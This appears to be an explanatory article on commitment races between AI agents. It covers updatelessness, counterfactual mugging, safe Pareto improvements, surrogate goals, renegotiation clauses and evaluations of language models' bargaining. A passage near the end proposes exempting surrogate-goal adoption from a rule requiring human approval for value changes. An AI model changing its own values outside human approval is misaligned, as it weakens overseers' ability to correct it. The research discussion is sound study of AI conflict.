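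Kokotajlo hopes that an AI that fell for the argument "commit now, before the others do" would fall for too many other bad arguments for haste to ever become dangerous, but he would not rely on it.

He later became fairly optimistic, though he still regarded the problem as one of his main priorities. He argued that real agents seldom start out as pure consequentialists, because evolution, culture or training gives them some resistance to exploitation. The calculation above partly supports him, since committing in that game stops being worthwhile once more than 10% of opponents would rather crash than give way. But an agent has to know how many opponents are like this before it commits, and an AI that has learned mostly from weak opponents may not.

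### What an agent loses by learning

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued that commitment races are one case of a general trade-off. Learning helps an agent make better decisions, but it can weaken the agent's bargaining position. Suppose a cautious driver plans to watch the other car and go straight only if the other driver swerves. If the other driver learns of this plan, it will go straight, knowing that the cautious driver will give way. By responding to the other's move, the cautious driver avoids a crash but lets the other driver decide who wins.

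An agent can learn about its opponent without observing it, by simulating the opponent, roughly guessing what it will do, or thinking about its incentives. Any of these can reveal something that makes the agent give way.

In a version of the counterfactual mugging that Nesov proposed, thinking can have the same effect as looking at a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if the digit had been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that computation could settle. If it gives even and odd equal probability, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as in the original problem. The digit is 8, so an updateful agent that calculates it will refuse to pay.

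*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, describes the same problem from a designer's position. An AI that can't yet calculate a distant digit must write a program, P, with all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive whatever P wins. The AI decides only whether P should pay if asked. This amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that considers both equally likely writes a P that pays. P must then pay even after proving that the digit is even, when it seems to P that it is being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4. To do this, P needs a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical facts that it keeps using after it has calculated the answers.

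It is less clear what Omega is predicting in this case. A commenter on the post asked what it means to say that an agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was even, if the digit is odd and a correct check would have shown this. Nesov answered that, in his version, Omega can edit a copy of the agent's code to replace the result of the calculation with "even", and then run the copy. That is easy if the result appears in one place in the program, but it is much harder to say how Omega should edit an agent to make it believe that 1 is even.

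As with the coin, a designer who already knew the digit would write a program that refuses to pay. In a commitment race, the unknown digit corresponds to what the agent's opponent will do, and the agent may learn something about that whenever it understands game theory better.

Soto argues that an agent still faces a tradeoff if it learns everything and then decides which information to ignore. If that decision depends on the information, an opponent can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has made this part of its decision from its prior and gained nothing from what it learned.

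An agent that knew exactly which situations it would face could avoid much of the problem. If it needed the digit of pi only for a television quiz, for example, it could commit to calculating the digit then and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know their future this well, and they may not know what they are about to discover.

A commenter on Soto's argument proposed a rule under which an agent updates on everything it calculates but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay in the original mugging and refuse in the version with pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that all other agents would adopt the same rule. An agent that follows it may give way after calculating that a stubborn opponent will not.

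### Whether information can harm an updateless agent

Yudkowsky thought this picture of agents that avoid information did not describe updatelessness. In his view, a sound updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, unless another agent punishes it specifically for knowing something. It responds to a new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning the fact cannot turn it against its earlier plan.

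Soto agreed with this account of updatelessness and said that the frightened agent was a caricature. The difficulty is deciding which of an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. An updateless driver can watch the other car throughout the game, but if its prior favoured going straight in all circumstances, it won't swerve whatever it sees. Letting more actions depend on what the agent learns helps it respond well, but in some situations also lets others exploit it. No rule can settle the right amount of dependence for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies.

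Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent will keep to its plan whatever it learns, but the plan is only as good as the prior it is based on.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, separates two kinds of bad commitment. An agent may commit foolishly because it never considered some reasonable alternative, and a version of updatelessness that makes room for new ideas could prevent that. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each will go straight if it assigns a high enough prior probability to the other swerving. FDT doesn't remove the problem either. Soto notes that an FDT agent also needs a prior about how its decision affects others, and that this prior may favour committing without further thought.

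Some people expect superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, to avoid these problems by converging on updatelessness. Soto put the chance below 50% that most of them would converge on the same well-defined degree of it, or on a high degree. Which information it makes sense for an agent to ignore depends on its prior and the order in which it learns things, and both may differ between AIs. Greater intelligence may not help much, because the opponents become more intelligent too. Soto compares this to Go, where improving makes it easier for a player to beat a human but not a copy of itself.

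Competition might not favour updateless agents. An agent that goes straight in Chicken because of its prior is like a gambler who stakes everything on a favourable bet. Gamblers who do this to maximise their expected winnings tend to go broke sooner than those who stake only part of their money. But updateful agents may lose most of their resources to opponents that exploit them, and Soto did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. He also thought it possible that most thinking is safe and that superintelligences would notice this before they got stuck in a race.

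### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. The Ultimatum game illustrates his alternative. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 each fair, and the first demands $6. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. If the first player demands $9, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to a demand earlier doesn't help the first player, because the second player's response depends only on the size of the demand.

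The same method works in the game of Chicken above, if both drivers swerving counts as the fair outcome. Against a driver committed to going straight, the other swerves with probability s. The committed driver then expects s − 10(1 − s) = 11s − 10, which is negative when s is below 10/11, or about 91%. With s just below that threshold, the driver using this policy loses about 1.8 on average in such an encounter, compared with 1 for always swerving, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough commitments.

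It would also make disagreements about fairness much less destructive. In the $100 example, the AI that considers $50 fair could accept the demand for $62.50 just under 80% of the time. The two would lose about one deal in five, which is far better than a war.

DiGiovanni argues that this policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy in response. Neither is guaranteed. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a negotiation differently or notice different evidence. An agent that refuses to let its policy depend on its opponent's can't safely assume that the opponent will be more accommodating. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

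When a defender of partial refusal raised it again in 2026, DiGiovanni answered that the other side may have committed while expecting a different policy. An agent that knows it will meet partial refusal has no reason to make an unfair demand, but this doesn't help if it committed before it knew. In the Chicken example, if a driver swerves just under 91% of the time, committing against that driver is barely unprofitable. Suppose an agent expects one opponent in ten to always swerve, the rest to swerve at this rate, and none to have committed already. Committing is then worth about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the agent commits. Drivers could deter it by swerving less often, but they would then crash more often with anyone who had already committed.

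*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, claimed that superintelligences would not need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it learns the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes provided it doesn't simulate the other agent. Both agents would then demand about half, and a suitable rule for punishing excessive demands would limit the losses from small mistakes. In the post's example, each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie and destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both finish with 47% of the pie.

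The author soon had doubts, and by 13 April put the chance that the solution worked at 75%, because an agent might imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it without meaning to. Three days later the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could improve its policy by making an exception and giving way to any opponent that made itself immovable before realising that the agent would make this exception. This avoids some fights without encouraging anyone to become immovable in order to exploit the exception. But if agents adopt it, those that commit themselves without thinking about others gain an advantage, and the race may start again. The author still thought that the punishment rule could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

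## Designs for committing without locking in conflict

A punishment rule limits the damage after two agents make incompatible demands. Designers can also try to make early commitments less dangerous by leaving an agent some freedom to revise its policy, adding a delay before a commitment binds, or arranging a less harmful substitute for conflict.

### Revising the policy without fully updating

Any real agent's prior omits some possibilities. Open-minded updatelessness lets an updateless agent add them later. When the agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then chooses its policy again using the corrected prior. It may also revise the prior after reflecting on what makes a prior reasonable. But it doesn't abandon its policy merely because it has seen the coin land tails.

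Suppose an agent that pays in the counterfactual mugging has never thought of No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. It then thinks of No-mega and decides that its prior should have given a 40% chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is now worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970 and refusing is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000, so the agent refuses, even though Omega is the one asking. With a 10% chance, it would have kept paying.

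In a commitment race, this could help an AI that punishes every demand above the Nash bargaining solution because it has never heard of any other standard of fairness. However, agents often think of a possibility because they have just encountered it. An AI facing a stubborn opponent must decide what probability it should have assigned to such opponents before it met one. If it tends to choose a high probability and then give way, others have a reason to be stubborn.

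In Martín Soto's slow-learning policy selection, an agent reasons a little, chooses a policy on that basis, and lets what it later learns by thinking affect its choices only gradually. In Chicken, it could work out how bad a crash would be before it works out what the other driver will do, so it wouldn't commit in complete ignorance. But the agent still has to trade off learning against bargaining power, and no speed of learning suits every prior.

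Agents that keep returning to a broad prior can also be influenced by worlds they have found no evidence for. For example, one possible world might be run by powerful lizards who reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings in every other world. An ordinary agent that finds no lizards stops considering them. An updateless agent that gave the lizards enough weight at the start keeps refusing the muggings, because its policy still earns the reward in the world where the lizards exist. Other imaginary creatures may reward the opposite behaviour, but their influence won't necessarily cancel out that of the lizards.

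### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Agents register commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, and each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

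In a game of Chicken with a one-minute delay, Alice registers a commitment to go straight at 0:01. Bob, who hasn't seen this, registers the same commitment at 0:02. During the delay, Bob submits the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers", and Alice submits "keep". When the system opens the decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

The delay also leaves time to bargain. Suppose that each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and Bob loses 20 if he swerves. Bob could offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20. An extra rule would let Alice make her withdrawal depend on Bob's later promise, so that he couldn't back out after she stopped.

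Alice still gains by registering first, so the protocol doesn't end the race, but a hasty commitment is no longer irreversible. Bob might also refuse to back down, hoping to frighten Alice or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest difficulty is enforcement, because the protocol works only if agents find it harder to bind themselves elsewhere, and an AI that can rewrite its own code may not need the shared system. Agents that bargain by predicting each other, without making contact, couldn't use it.

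### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents could instead keep their demands and make conflict less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They defined a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) as a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

In their setting, each player hands the game to a delegate whose choices the player can't predict. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates reach in game G, and let uᵢ be its value to player i. A modified game G′ is an SPI on G if, with certainty:

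uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i

For example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert by sending its army. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The governments could instead forbid the commissions to raise an army, so that they can make the demand only by sending their country's leader. The governments would also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as just as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same choice as before, with payoffs they value the same way. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders would now turn up in the desert and nobody would get hurt.

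This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also make its instructions depend on the other government doing the same, or its unarmed commission could face an army.

Nobody has to predict how often the commissions would have gone to war, or agree on who deserves the desert. This is a big advantage over Yudkowsky's method of sometimes refusing unfair demands, which works well only against agents that expect it. But finding an SPI can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game.

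### Surrogate goals

One agent can apply the same idea to threats by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal for others to threaten instead of what the agent's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Alice loses $100 and Bob loses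 nothing.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burning money. She also needs a reason to switch to the new threat, since both threats are equally good for her. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the new threat, or less willing to give in to the old one. If he makes it less willing and Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, he has only made his agent more stubborn. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses another obstacle, private information. Alice and Bob may not know how attractive each threat is to the other side, so Bob may choose a surrogate that is too weak to attract the threat, or one so strong that his agent gives up more than before.

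Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted models to give in to both equally often. Their most elaborate method used three separate prompts. The first detected a surrogate threat, the second translated it into the ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response to the translation. The last prompt therefore omitted the fact that the original threat was harmless. That information might have made the model less willing to give in.

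This method and fine-tuning worked about equally well, and both did far better than simply instructing the model to adopt the goal. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, whereas fine-tuning and simple instructions sometimes changed the models' behaviour badly in other situations. The experiment shows that a model can respond consistently to threats, but not that real threateners would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. Also, all the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

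### Renegotiation and inflated demands

An agent with a renegotiation clause bargains as it otherwise would. But if the agents' demands clash and the other agent has a matching clause, both accept an outcome that is better for each than conflict. For example, they might simulate a war and honour its result.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units and each demands 60. Without a clause, they fight, gain nothing and lose 50 each. With a clause, they still demand 60, but when the demands clash, each receives the 40 units it would have had by conceding. The remaining 20 go to neither. Each AI ends up 90 units better off than after a conflict.

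But the clause may change what they demand. Suppose one AI expects its opponent to concede to a demand of 60 with 80% probability and to a demand of 90 with 60% probability. Otherwise, the opponent will demand 60 itself. The AI's options are worth:

| | Demand 60 | Demand 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−50) = 38 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × (−50) = 34 |
| With the clause | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 |

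Without the clause, the risk of conflict keeps the demand down to 60, but with it, 90 is the better demand. If both AIs reason this way, they both demand 90, and the clause guarantees them only 10 each. The opponent also has less reason to concede to a demand of 60, because it gets 40 whether it concedes or also demands 60.

An agent may therefore refuse to join an SPI unless it knows that joining won't lead the other side to demand more. The research agenda that DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026 considers two versions of this condition:

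- **Participation independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join.

An AI that demands 90 from every opponent, whether or not they have a clause, meets the first condition. It fails the second if it chose 90 because it expected most opponents to have a clause and would otherwise have chosen 60. The second condition would prevent this increase from 60 to 90, but it is harder to check because it depends on why the AI chose its demand. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

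### What the proofs establish

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when agents would choose to renegotiate for their own benefit. In their model, players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player chooses the best program given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs may be wrong.

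They first proved that adding a renegotiation clause to the program a player was going to use never lowers that player's expected payoff, provided it is certain that nobody will punish the player for adding it. If the other program won't renegotiate, nothing changes, and if both programs agree on a replacement, neither player is worse off. This result shows only that having the clause is at least as good as not having it, so they also assumed that players choose to renegotiate when indifferent.

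Players could still disagree about which replacement to use, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes they share. They proved that, under similar assumptions, players will choose programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse.

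In one example, two AI assistants choose among three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both get 0. The theorem guarantees each assistant at least 1. In the 100-unit case, it guarantees each AI 40 only if neither can demand more than 60. If either can demand everything, the guarantee is 0, which is still better than losing 50.

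The assumption about punishment is the weakest part. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a player has no reason to punish a clause that doesn't leave it worse off. But a player might bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs at all, without examining the details of their programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges in its agenda that the published algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only to opponents who don't do this seems to fix the problem, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally. The proof also doesn't cover cases where one agent commits first, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may extend to them.

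Oesterheld has identified a different gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI improves on each original strategy but may not improve on every alternative to it. With the clause, two AIs that demand 60 get 40 each instead of −50, but they would have got 50 each if both had demanded 50 without any clause. It is therefore unclear why they should modify their original strategies rather than choose different ones. The 2024 theorem offers a partial answer because it applies to any program a player was considering, including one that demands 50. Another answer is to adopt a surrogate goal first and decide on all other commitments afterwards, so that players don't use the goal to justify reckless demands.

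### Commitments that outsiders can check

Most of these schemes require one agent to inspect another's internal workings. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards, so that courts or the threat of reputational damage could enforce them.

In their main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce a claim or send its navy. They agree to play a "token game" first, in which each writes down a choice, and then to carry out a lottery assigned to that pair of choices:

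| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same reasons as before for choosing between the options, and neither can end up worse off. The bottom row is a coin flip between both announcing and both sending navies, so even this SPI leaves a 50% chance of war when both choose to fight.

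How hard it is to find an SPI depends on what the players can promise. When token outcomes can stand for lotteries, a computer can quickly determine whether an SPI exists. When each must stand for a single outcome, this is still fast for any fixed number of players. If players can promise only not to take certain actions, the problem is NP-complete. If all the players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to act on that information, an SPI exists whenever play could otherwise end in an outcome that is worse for everyone than it needs to be. If only one player makes such a promise, finding an SPI is NP-hard.

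### Whether AIs will keep the option open

DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort, since every party can benefit from them, but doesn't consider this certain enough given how destructive a conflict could be. An early AI, or the people overseeing it, might make a crude commitment that rules out SPIs. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

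The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before it settles its demands still has something to lose when it chooses them. If it sets its demands first, knowing that any threats will soon be harmless to it, it has little reason to moderate them, and others may refuse to cooperate.

A commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni answers that an AI could understand SPIs perfectly and still be bound by something an earlier system did, and that AIs may improve in other ways without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The first point is stronger, because an AI can't undo a truly binding commitment by becoming more intelligent. The second has less support, because AI has recently advanced very quickly in mathematics, which SPI theory draws on, although knowing when to delay a commitment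 is a different skill from proving theorems about one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing current models for such mistakes. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. In April, the Center's informal impression was that models were "mostly poor" at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. DiGiovanni expected clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and was unsure how much they would reveal about future AIs.
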